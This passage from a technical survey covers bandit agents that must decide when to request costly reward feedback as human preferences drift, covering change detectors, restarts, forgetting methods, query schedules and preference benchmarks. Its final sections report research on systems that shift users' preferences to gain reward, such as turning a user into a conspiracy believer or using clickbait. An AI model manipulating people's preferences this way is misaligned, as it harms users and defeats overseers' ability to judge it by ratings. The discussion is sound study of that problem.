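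Sometimes the assistant needs no new ratings after an alarm, provided it keeps those it has collected since the change. If each style has 680 old ratings and the styles then swap, a GLR test with δ = 0.05 needs about 215 ratings of a style after the swap to raise an alarm. If the assistant has been rating both styles equally, it then has about 215 fresh ratings of each, more than the 90 per style in the first row. Some methods discard such ratings. *Anytime Tracking CUSUM* (ATC), from Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi's *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026), keeps only the latest observation after an alarm. That loses little when observations arrive without a query, but the assistant has to ask for each rating. A burst of new queries is most useful when the alarm is based on few ratings, or on a shift in the questions, which gives no information about rewards.

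### Restarting one arm or all of them

GLR-klUCB, the method of Besson and colleagues, has two versions. With a global restart, an alarm on any arm erases the data on every arm. With a local restart, an alarm on one arm erases only that arm's data, and the method counts the rounds since the last restart separately for each arm.

Suppose detailed answers stay at 0.6 and brief ones rise from 0.4 to 0.8. After a local restart, the assistant can reuse its 680 old ratings of detailed answers, so it needs only about 36 new ratings of brief ones to cut the chance of a wrong choice to 0.2%. After a global restart, it needs about 84 new ratings of each style, or 168 in total, for the same accuracy.

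A local restart does badly when the arms change together. If the styles swap and the assistant has been watching only detailed answers, it asks about those again and finds a mean of 0.4. Its old estimate for brief answers is also 0.4, so the two styles look tied to it, although brief answers are now better by 0.2. A global restart would make it ask about both styles again.

*Distribution-dependent and Time-uniform Bounds for Piecewise i.i.d Bandits* (2019) gives a medical reason to study changes that affect every arm together. When a bacterium or virus changes, its response to all the available treatments can change at once. The paper also warns that forced exploration is extremely risky in health care because it gives patients treatments that look worse. If every change affects all the treatments, doctors can watch for changes in the results of the treatment they already use, and reconsider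 all of them after an alarm.

### Forgetting without an alarm

An agent can also forget old rewards continuously. A sliding window drops every reward older than a fixed age, and discounting multiplies the weight of each old reward by a number slightly below 1 each round. Both are hard to tune, according to *DARLING* (2026), because too much forgetting makes the estimates noisy and too little leaves them biased towards conditions that no longer hold.

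An agent that pays for rewards can measure a rating's age in ratings or in questions, and the choice affects whether it asks again. If the window holds the last 1,000 ratings, an assistant that stops asking keeps them forever. If it holds the ratings from the last 10,000 questions, it is empty after 10,000 questions without a request, and the assistant has to ask again or guess. Discounting by question works more gradually. With a factor of 0.9999, 680 ratings count as 250 after 10,000 questions without a request and as 92 after 20,000, so the assistant becomes unsure and has a reason to ask. Measuring age in questions makes an alarm unnecessary, but the assistant also asks again when nothing has changed. With the 10,000-question window, it would request about 100 ratings in each of the ten windows of a 100,000-question run.

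| What the agent discards | Change it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards, after an alarm | An abrupt change in every arm | Repeats queries on arms that stayed the same |
| One arm's rewards, after an alarm | Abrupt changes in separate arms | Keeps outdated estimates after a common change |
| Rewards older than a window | Steady drift | Repeats queries in quiet periods |
| Old rewards bit by bit, by discounting | Steady drift | Old rewards linger after a jump |
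| Nothing, but it stores each set of conditions | Conditions that return | No help with conditions it has never met |

Experiments by Gafni and colleagues support explicit restarts for abrupt changes. Their agent sees a noisy number each round and must track its mean. ATC had a lower total squared error than a window of 30 observations or a discount of 0.98 on a record of processor use in Amazon's data centres with four marked jumps. The window and the discount both adapted more slowly. ATC also did better on simulated data with five jumps. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) reports similar gains in nine bandit settings for a detector combined with forced exploration and a standard algorithm that restarts after alarms.

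Forgetting may add little to an algorithm that already responds to change. In *NCCL-BOT* (2026), a study of bandits that choose how graphics processors exchange data, plain UCB-1 had a loss of 6.60% after an abrupt change and 10.9% under gradual change, compared with 5.88% and 10.7% with forgetting. The paper still recommends forgetting as a safeguard because it hardly affects runs in which nothing changes. Agents in the study that committed permanently had the linear loss described earlier, whatever their exploration budget.

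*Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann et al., 2026) applies forgetting to MDPs, where an agent may not return to a state for a long time. The method picks states at random and moves the agent's value estimates for them towards a baseline, so outdated estimates fade even for states the agent no longer visits. It had the best average rank across six changing environments without restarts or change detection. It changes the estimates but not the agent's confidence in them, so an agent that has to request reward feedback would still need a rule for when to ask.

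An agent can also reuse old observations instead of discarding them. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a method that corrects them to match current conditions when the drift has a regular structure. The method also stores what it learned under each earlier set of conditions for reuse. If a user wants brief answers on workdays and detailed ones at weekends, an assistant that has stored both preferences needs only enough ratings to tell which applies.

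### A high rate after the alarm and a low rate later

A fixed query budget leaves less for later if the assistant spends more after an alarm. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, worked out a schedule that keeps the total the same. They studied classifiers that label items in a stream and can ask a human expert for the true label of a share b of them. After an alarm at time t₀, the share becomes

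- b_high from t₀ to t₁,
- b_low from t₁ to t₀ + ΔT,
- b again after that,

where t₁ = t₀ + ΔT · (b − b_low) / (b_high − b_low).

The best of the nine settings they compared was b_high = 4b, b_low = b/2 and ΔT = 1,000. With these values, the high rate lasts 143 steps and the low rate 857, and together they use as many labels as 1,000 steps at the ordinary rate.

Castellani and colleagues compared a variable schedule with a constant one on synthetic and real data, inducing a drift halfway through most of the streams and repeating every experiment 50 times. Labels arrived after a random delay. The variable schedule was significantly more accurate for every method they tried, and in some cases a 5% label budget performed nearly as well as labelling everything.

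A burst of 143 steps would be too short for the assistant. Suppose it asks for one rating per 100 questions and needs 200 ratings to relearn after an alarm. While relearning, it uses the wrong style half the time, so it loses an average of 0.1 per question. The low rate is again half the ordinary rate.

| Rate after the alarm | Questions needed for 200 ratings | Loss while relearning | Questions at the low rate afterwards |
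|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as before | 20,000 | 2,000 | none |
| 4 in 100 | 5,000 | 500 | 30,000 |
| Every question | 200 | 20 | 39,600 |

All three rows use the same number of ratings over time. Asking on every question works best here, but a user may not answer 200 prompts in a row, and with delayed answers the assistant would send many requests before it could learn from any. The low rate is also a risk, because if the styles swap again during those 39,600 questions, ratings come in half as fast and the assistant takes twice as long to notice. Castellani and colleagues list several drifts in quick succession and long continuous drifts as open questions.

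The alarms came from a detector that monitored the inputs. This worked because most of the drifts were made by corrupting the most informative input features. A change in the user's taste alone would not have triggered an alarm.

An agent can also respond in stages. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe a 2018 method by Krawczyk and colleagues that labels more items after a warning, starts training a second classifier in the background, and replaces the old one only if the detector confirms the drift. After a false warning, the method has therefore used some extra labels but keeps the old classifier.

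### A false alarm and a missed alarm

Suppose the usual two styles have means of 0.6 and 0.4, the query cost is 1 and 80,000 questions remain. Nothing has changed, but a run of bad luck triggers an alarm and the assistant restarts from nothing. It collects 180 new ratings, for a query cost of 180, and loses another 18 because 90 of the rated answers are brief. There is also a 0.3% chance that the new ratings favour brief answers by accident, which would lose 0.2 on nearly every remaining question. This adds about 50 to the expected loss, bringing the total for the false alarm to about 250.

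If the styles swap and the detector never raises an alarm, the assistant loses 16,000, or 64 times as much. A designer should therefore accept more false alarms than statisticians usually do. Raising δ, the accepted probability of a false alarm, from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the number of ratings of a style that the GLR test needs after the swap from about 215 to about 167. At one rating per 100 questions, alternating between the styles, the alarm comes about 9,600 questions earlier, which reduces the loss by 1,900. The additional false alarms add at most about 110 to the average loss, so the higher δ is worthwhile if the probability of a swap is above roughly 6%.

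Too many false alarms can still increase error over a long run. Gafni and colleagues compared ATC, whose threshold rises with time, with a detector that kept a fixed threshold. In runs with one early change, the fixed threshold gave a lower error at first because it reacted faster. But its false alarms kept accumulating, each discarding good data, and in longer runs its error exceeded ATC's. ATC also raised far too many alarms on the processor data when the researchers set its noise level to half the best-fitting value.

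A missed alarm also harms later detection. When a detector misses a change, it keeps using the earlier observations as its picture of normal conditions, although they now mix two periods. Gafni and colleagues call this "endogenous confounding". The evidence for the next change is proportional to

(n₁ · n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · (gap)²,

where n₁ is the number of observations between the last restart and the change, n₂ is the number since the change, and the gap is the distance between the new mean and the *average* of everything since the last restart.

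Suppose the mean rating for detailed answers is 0.4 over their first 200 ratings and 0.6 over the next 600, while the mean for brief answers falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the ratings matched these means exactly, a GLR test with δ = 0.05 would miss the rise for detailed answers, because the evidence would reach only 12.1 and the threshold is 13.0. The means then swap back, so detailed answers return to 0.4. If the assistant had noticed the rise and kept only the 600 later ratings, it would compare new ratings with a mean of 0.6, a gap of 0.2, and need about 220 of them to raise an alarm. Because it missed the rise, it compares them with 0.55, the mean of all 800 ratings. The gap is then 0.15, and it needs about 490.

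An assistant that compares the two styles' overall averages switches a little earlier, when the averages cross after 400 new ratings of each. If each style gets a rating every 40 questions, the assistant switches 7,200 questions later than it would have with a clean reference, at a loss of 1,440.

Gafni and colleagues prove that this effect is limited for ATC. A missed change reduces the evidence for the next one by an amount that grows at most logarithmically with the time since the last restart. A change that contaminated the reference badly would have left enough evidence to trigger an alarm itself, so ATC can ignore small or brief changes and still catch large ones. With S changes, its total squared error is of order (S + 1)·log T for a fixed noise level and range of means, and no method can do much better. These results are for an agent that sees every observation without asking and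 only has to estimate a mean.

### Forgetting only what has moved

A user who starts to prefer shorter answers probably still wants them to be correct. Restarting discards what the assistant has learned about both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tries to discard only the outdated part. Its program chooses one of several language-model responses for a user and receives the user's rating of that response.

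A small neural network turns the user and a response into a list of features, g, and predicts the rating r̂ from them. A matrix records how much data the program has seen in each direction of the feature space:

A = λI + Σ g·gᵀ, with uncertainty σ = √(gᵀ A⁻¹ g).

Here, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the initial uncertainty. Each rating reduces the uncertainty along its own direction. In standard methods the uncertainty never grows back, so the program stops exploring the directions with the least uncertainty, even after the user's preferences there have changed. PEARL adds the following steps.

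1. It keeps a running average ε of its prediction errors for each user, and chooses the response with the highest r̂ + 4·ε·σ. The program explores more with users whose ratings it predicts badly.
2. If the error on a new rating r is larger than ε, it adds 0.01·(r − r̂)²·g·gᵀ to A⁻¹, which raises the uncertainty along g only. The uncertainty can't rise above its level before any data.
3. It then updates the running average to 0.3·ε + 0.7·|r − r̂|.

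For example, suppose λ = 1 and the program has 100 ratings along a direction for answer length and 100 along a separate direction for formality. It then receives a rating that concerns only length and differs from its prediction by 0.6. The program now treats its evidence on length as if it came from about 75 ratings, and its evidence on formality stays the same. If ε was 0.1, it rises to 0.45.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After training PEARL on part of the data, they inverted all of some users' ratings, so that each of those users' best response became the worst. The table shows the average reward after ten passes through the data, with half of the users' ratings inverted.

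| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No updates after the change | 0.541 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Updates, but no deliberate exploration | 0.601 |
| Fixed exploration weight | 0.610 |
| Better of two discount rates | 0.614 |
| Exploration guided by errors (step 1 and 3 only) | 0.616 |
| Best full restart | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |

When no users' ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the method without exploration scored 0.684, a difference that was not statistically significant. When three quarters of the users changed, the program that never updated scored 0.480, below random choice at 0.537.

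These results are limited evidence about selective forgetting. The experiment inverted every preference of the affected users, so it tested whether PEARL can relearn some users' preferences while leaving other users' alone, not whether it can relearn one of a user's preferences and keep the rest. PEARL's lead also took repeated passes to appear, and in live use people don't rate the same responses ten times. After a single pass, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the method without exploration when a quarter of the users had changed, and level with it when half had. When preferences moved gradually over three passes and then settled, the extra uncertainty of step 2 added only 0.2 points.

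PEARL also needs a rating after every choice. If the ratings stop, it has no new errors to measure, so ε stays where it was and the uncertainty never grows. Yes-or-no ratings would weaken PEARL because its running average of errors would barely change when the reward does. For a prediction of 0.6, the average absolute error on such ratings is 0.48 while the true mean is 0.6, and only 0.52 after the mean falls to 0.4. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy leave such ratings to future work.

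### What should trigger the next query

An agent that has stopped asking for reward feedback could start again because it calculates that a query is worth making, because a detector raises an alarm, or because an overseer requires a minimum number of queries.

An agent's own calculation of when to ask again works well if its beliefs about change are right. Suppose the assistant can check for a swap with 50 ratings of each style, which lowers its total reward by 110, including the loss from giving brief answers. If it believes a swap has probability h per question and it checks every I questions, it expects to lose 110/I per question from checking and about 0.1·h·I per question from undetected swaps. The total loss is smallest at I = √(1,100/h), so an assistant that expects one swap in 100,000 questions would check about every 10,500 questions.

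If the assistant thinks a swap has less than about a 2% chance of happening in the whole run, no check seems worthwhile. At 2%, it believes halfway through that there is a 1% chance a swap has already happened. Finding one would save 0.2 on each of the remaining 50,000 questions, or 10,000 in total, so a check would gain 100 on average, less than the 110 it uses up. The assistant acts correctly on its beliefs but still loses 16,000 if the swap comes at question 20,000, because it sees nothing that could correct those beliefs while it isn't asking for feedback.

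A detector doesn't need an assumption about how often rewards change, but one that relies on ratings can't raise an alarm if the assistant never asks for any. A few ratings may not be enough either. Castellani and colleagues show results for one dataset, using a common detector that had only the labels the program asked for. It worked well only if the program asked for more than a quarter of all labels and received them within about 200 steps. With fewer or later labels, it missed the drift or reported it after the classifier had already recovered.

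How the agent chooses its queries also affects which changes the detector can find. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget*, point out that a program that asks only about items it is unsure of gets labels near the boundary between classes, so it may never detect changes far from that boundary. They randomly vary the threshold for asking, so that the program sometimes asks about items it is sure of. An assistant that is certain about spreadsheet questions would likewise need occasional ratings on them.

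Requiring a minimum rate of queries works whatever the agent believes. HyQue does a version of this by adding queries when it falls too far behind an even pace. The rate is hard to choose. The table assumes, as before, that 100 ratings are enough to reveal a swap and that the assistant alternates between the styles.

| Required rate | Loss if nothing changes | Loss if the styles swap after question 20,000 |
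|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 16,090 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,100 | 3,080 |
| 1 in 20 | 5,500 | 5,880 |

At one rating in 1,000 questions, the assistant collects only 80 ratings after the swap and never notices it, so the overseer pays for ratings that have no effect. At one in 20, the assistant notices within 2,000 questions and loses far less than one that never asks. But it spends about 4,000 more on ratings than at one in 100, and saves only about 1,600 by noticing sooner. At one in 100, the assistant still misses swaps that last fewer than 10,000 questions.

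Grouping the required ratings can halve the average loss from the delay in detecting a swap. If the overseer asks for 100 ratings in a row every 10,000 questions, it uses the same number of ratings as asking on one question in 100, but the next check comes on average only about 5,000 questions after a swap at a random moment. At worst, the swap comes just after a check and the delay is still 10,000 questions.

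Like the agent, the overseer has to guess how often rewards change and can be just as wrong. But the overseer may know things that the agent can't observe, such as a new law or a new group of users, and can schedule a check when they take effect. A minimum rate of asking also keeps a detector supplied with ratings. In DE-CuSum, the number μ serves this purpose inside the agent by making the detector look again after each pause, provided that the agent can't set μ to zero.

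None of the studies named so far tests an imposed minimum against an agent that chooses for itself when to ask. The comparison by Castellani and colleagues comes closest. Their constant budget, which resembles an overseer's fixed schedule, did worse than a schedule that a detector could change, with the same number of labels for both. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared a fixed exploration weight with one that followed the program's own errors, and found a difference of only 0.6 points. But their program saw a rating after every choice, so a wrong belief could never make it stop asking for feedback. A direct test would give both kinds of agent the same number of queries and include runs in which the agent wrongly believes that nothing changes.

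## Human preferences that drift

When rewards come from people, how often an agent should check for changes depends on how often, how far, and in what pattern their preferences change. An assistant can safely stop asking a user whose tastes stay the same for years, but not one whose tastes shift every few weeks.

### How far ratings move in two weeks

For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, such as how much they liked spicy food or taking risks. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, then named and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated those six preferences again.

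Participants gave all six ratings both times for 470 events that had happened or were under way. Li and colleagues count an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which was true of 17.5% of events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This share depends heavily on the three-point threshold.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that changed preferences | Average size of the moves that counted |
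|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 |

Some of this movement is probably noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice even when their taste stays the same. In a rough calculation where nobody's taste changes and every rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, about 46% of events pass the two-point test, as in the survey, but only about 4% pass the three-point test. The rest of the three-point moves could come from real changes in taste or a few very erratic raters. One check would be to compare these events with planned events that fell through. Li and colleagues leave those out of their estimate, but the data they released would allow the comparison.

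If the large moves are real, they are frequent enough to matter. An event that changed preferences moved 2.61 of the six ratings on average, and each rating had about a 7.6% chance of a large move per event. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions a day, its user has one such event every two weeks, and each large move reverses which style of answer is better. The better style then changes about once every 18,000 questions. With the earlier example of a check that costs 110 and a gap of 0.2 between the styles, the assistant should check about every 4,500 questions, or every 45 days.

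The true rate is probably lower, because participants named the preferences they expected the event to affect, and a large shift in a rating doesn't always change which option is best. The participants were also unusual in that all but one were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

Participants also forecast their own ratings up to 12 weeks ahead. Li and colleagues release these forecasts but report no figure for their accuracy. They cite research on projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's tastes will change. If the participants have this bias, their forecasts will show less change than their later ratings, and an assistant couldn't reliably reduce its queries by asking users how long a preference will last.

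### Whether language models notice a change

Li and colleagues used the survey to set how often preferences change in a benchmark for language models. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion might become a chief executive and then want direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

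Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Such low scores are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history.

Outdated preferences explain only part of the difficulty. On average, the models correctly answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences and 27.9% of those about unchanged ones. When they chose wrongly, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. This excess came mainly from the 981 questions generated by one model, o3, where the rate was 38.2%. On questions from the two other generators, it was 25.7% and 24.6%. The rate was higher in some variants of the test, such as one with a looser filter on the questions, where it was 54.3%.

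A separate test on 200 questions used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

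Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help, so trouble finding the evidence was not the models' problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference helped a lot. Part of Gemini 4 Argon's gain may have nothing to do with the sentence's content, because an irrelevant sentence in the same place raised its score by 4.6 points. The irrelevant sentence made no difference to GPT-6 Astra.

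The added sentence is roughly what an assistant would learn by asking. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would think to ask, since the model can only choose one of the five replies. Events in real life may also be weaker hints than the benchmark's events. Three people were told the old preference and read the messages about the event, and a majority of them picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. But a language model had invented each event to explain the change. A real user who becomes a chief executive might want direct advice, or might want the Socratic discussions even more than before.

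### Learning from feedback while tastes change

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, describe a system that summarizes product reviews for a particular shopper. It sorts review sentences into ten aspects, such as fragrance or packaging, and keeps an estimate of how much the shopper cares about each. It selects sentences that match the estimate, a language model rewrites them as a summary, and the shopper gives the summary a score f between 0 and 1. The weight of each aspect k then changes in proportion to

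new weight of k ∝ old weight of k · exp( η · (f − b) · z_k ),

where b is a running average of past scores, z_k is the share of aspect k in the selected sentences, and η is the learning rate.

For example, suppose the only two aspects are fragrance, with a weight of 0.6, and packaging, with a weight of 0.4. The summary is 80% about fragrance, and the shopper scores it 0.3 when the running average is 0.7. With η = 1, the weight of fragrance falls to 0.54 and the weight of packaging rises to 0.46.

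Roy and colleagues simulated a shopper whose interest moves steadily from one aspect to another. A version that always selected the best-matching sentences recovered poorly after the shift, while a version that added randomness to the selection moved its estimate towards the new interest, with a lag. If the system rarely selects an aspect, it receives few scores that could show a new interest in it, as with arms that an agent hardly plays.

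The system gets a score after every summary and isn't penalized for asking, so it never stops. However, its learning rate shrinks over time. If the constant that sets the pace of this decay is 1, the rate at round 400 is half that at round 100, so the system adapts to a late change more slowly than to an early one. The only evidence that it follows drift comes from simulation. In a study with 61 people, participants preferred the personalized summaries in 69.9% of comparisons, but they judged the summaries for a given viewing scenario, and no preference changed during the study.

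*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) applies discounting to a robot that shows a user two movements and asks which is better. Its method, discounted preference bandits, describes each movement by a few features, such as its height above the table and its distance from the user, and learns a weight for each feature. A discount factor γ sets how fast old choices lose influence. The robot selects pairs whose estimated difference is large or uncertain, so users see some movements they probably like while it learns.

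The paper proves that regret is at most of order B·√(dT), up to logarithmic factors, with B changes, d features and T rounds. Regret per round is therefore guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if B grows more slowly than √T. The error bound behind this result applies to rounds where the preference has stayed the same for the last ln(1/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) rounds, which is about 23 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 460 for γ = 0.99.

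In one simulation, the preference changed every 30 rounds, nine times in all, then stayed fixed for another 120 rounds. In three environments, the method estimated the weights more accurately and had lower regret than several existing query methods, which assume fixed preferences. It asks for new comparisons in every batch until the run ends. It measures age in comparisons, so a robot that stopped asking would keep its last estimate.

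Discounting can also help when training language models. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, but existing versions ignore when people made their choices. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) modifies the method to give recent choices more weight. In tests with drifting preferences, the resulting models did significantly better than those trained without regard to time, and they did no worse when preferences were fixed.

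The researchers introduced this drift into the data themselves, just as the PEARL experiment inverted users' ratings. These studies show that training on outdated feedback can do harm, but not how much it harms assistants already in use, whose training feedback goes out of date as fast as people change.

### Why a new rating may differ from an old one

When a user who used to like detailed answers rates one as useless, the user's taste may have changed. The rating may also be noise, the user may have learned something about their own taste, or someone else may be using the account.

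*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that watches a person who is still learning which options they like by trying them, as people do when they rearrange a desk. If the robot assumes that the person already chooses what they like best, it infers the wrong preferences from their early choices, even if their underlying taste never changes.

A change may also be temporary. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models people as switching between a few preference modes, or moods, partly in response to how others behave. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that methods for learning rewards from people can misclassify changes in mood, hunger or beliefs as changes in preference. For example, people who have just eaten breakfast don't want another one, though they like breakfast as much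 as before.

One new rating can't distinguish these cases. In the earlier example of a drop from 0.8 to 0.4, a rating of "useless" raised the estimated chance of a drop only from 5% to 14%. Several ratings close together can distinguish noise from the other explanations, but they can't show which of the other explanations is right.

| Reason for the different rating | Evidence that would reveal it | What to do with the old ratings |
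|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ratings on the same day disagree as much as ratings months apart | Keep them all |
| Drift | Ratings on the same day agree with each other but not with old ones | Discount or discard them |
| The user has learned | As with drift, but the changes follow new experience and become smaller over time | Discard those from before the user had tried both styles |
| Another person | Knowing who gave each rating | Keep a separate set for each person |
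| A passing mood | The old preference returns | Store them for the next time |

The assistant can check for noise by asking more often for a short time. It can act on the new ratings whether they come from drift or learning, but it should expect learning to slow down as the user gains experience. To recognize another person, it needs to ask a different question, because it can't identify the person from usefulness ratings, however many it collects.

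### When the agent changes what people want

The bandit models in the earlier sections assume that rewards change for reasons outside the agent's control. Preferences may instead change because of what the agent does. In the robot paper's example, users prefer cautious movements at first, then movements that get the job done as they get used to the robot. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) studies a recommender whose users' preferences depend on the items it has shown them before.

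Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It extends an ordinary MDP in two ways. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

then give the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change both. The agent influences the person if their cognitive states evolve differently than they would have under an "inaction" policy that always does nothing.

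In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him one, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

| Bob's state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while believing Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to both reward functions. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, which has a single reward function.

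### Whose judgement counts

To choose a policy, the designer has to decide which version of Bob judges each action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this. For each one, the table compares always showing conspiracy theories with never showing any, over ten steps that start with the natural Bob. The totals are calculated from the rewards above.

| Rule | Who judges | Never show | Always show |
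|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | 100 | −1,000 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not influence him | 100 | Not allowed |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking only one step ahead | Chosen | Rejected |
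| Privileged reward | The Bob whom the designer considers right | 100 if natural, −1,000 if believer | −1,000 if natural, 1,000 if believer |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Allowed | Not allowed |

The first two rules favour turning Bob into a believer. Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble this rule, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. They compare final reward to the usual training of language models on human ratings, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

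The other rules seem to protect Bob, as long as the designer who uses privileged reward trusts the natural Bob. But the same numbers also apply to Diana's case. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a program can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges (−100). Once energized, she wants them (100), even for times when she will be tired again. Every rule that protects Bob also stops the program from nudging Diana. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of influencing Bob, and no rule that uses only these numbers can separate the two cases.

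Each protective rule also has its own problems. If Bob starts out as a believer, initial reward and myopic reward both keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in" in the case of initial reward. Initial reward can also push people into states they will hate. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so a system that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become one, although he will be unhappy. ParetoUD never leaves any version of the person worse off than inaction would, but it often permits only inaction. Several of the rules also need a clear definition of inaction, which is hard to give for an assistant that has to answer somehow.

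Looking less far ahead doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence people. In Bob's case, influence raises total real-time reward only if the run has at least three steps. But clickbait raises reward immediately and lowers it later, when users stop trusting the system's recommendations, so only a short-sighted system uses it. Carroll and colleagues also consider cases with two cognitive states where the person can't change back. They prove that if the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than any attainable without it, maximizing real-time reward always leads to influence over a long enough run.

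Adding Bob's cognitive state to the ordinary state of an MDP doesn't solve the problem either. If each action is judged in the state where it happens, the result is real-time reward. Otherwise, the designer still has to choose who judges each action.

### What asking again can't settle

A new query shows what Bob wants now. Suppose a system has shown him conspiracy theories for a year and then asks whether to continue. He rates continuing 100 and stopping −100, so his ratings favor the policy that produced them. Carroll and colleagues make this point about regularly retraining a reward model, since a person who is already locked in may just repeat that they want to stay as they are.

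Dynamic regret doesn't reveal the problem either. Doing nothing is the best action for the natural Bob, and showing conspiracy theories is the best action for the believer, so a system that always does nothing and one that keeps showing a believer conspiracy theories both have zero dynamic regret.

Testing for changes in preferences can even cause them. The earlier sections recommended testing a neglected option with several queries in a row. If the system tests conspiracy theories on the natural Bob five times in a row, the ratings are −100, 100, 100, 100 and 100, which average 60, compared with 10 for doing nothing. A change detector would correctly flag the jump from −100 to 100 as a change in Bob's taste, and the system would switch to conspiracy theories, even though its own test caused the change.

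*HorizonBench* also assumes that the user's current judgement is the one that counts, since a reply is correct if it fits their current preference. This is reasonable for a user who now wants direct advice, but less obviously so for Alice, another example from Carroll and colleagues. For health reasons, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. A query would show that she wants fast food now, which the assistant already knows, but not whether her earlier instruction should still count.

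An agent that has stopped asking for feedback learns even less. Suppose an assistant has settled on doing users' spreadsheet tasks instead of teaching them how. One user loses interest in learning because the assistant does everything, while another still wants to learn and is frustrated. If both type the same requests, the assistant can't tell them apart, just as it can't detect rewards that drift while the states stay the same. If it asked for ratings, the frustrated user would give a low one, but the user whose preferences it had changed would give a high one.

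To measure its own influence, the assistant has to compare users it has treated differently. For example, it could teach 500 randomly chosen users for three months, do the tasks of 500 others, and then ask all of them whether they prefer to be taught or to have their tasks done. If 40% of the first group and 75% of the second want it to do their tasks, the 35-point difference is far larger than chance would produce, so the assistant's behaviour caused it. An agent in its commitment phase treats everyone the same way, so it can't make this comparison even if it starts asking again. The comparison measures only how much the assistant changed its users' preferences. The designer still has to decide whether to serve the preferences of the users it taught or of those whose tasks it did.
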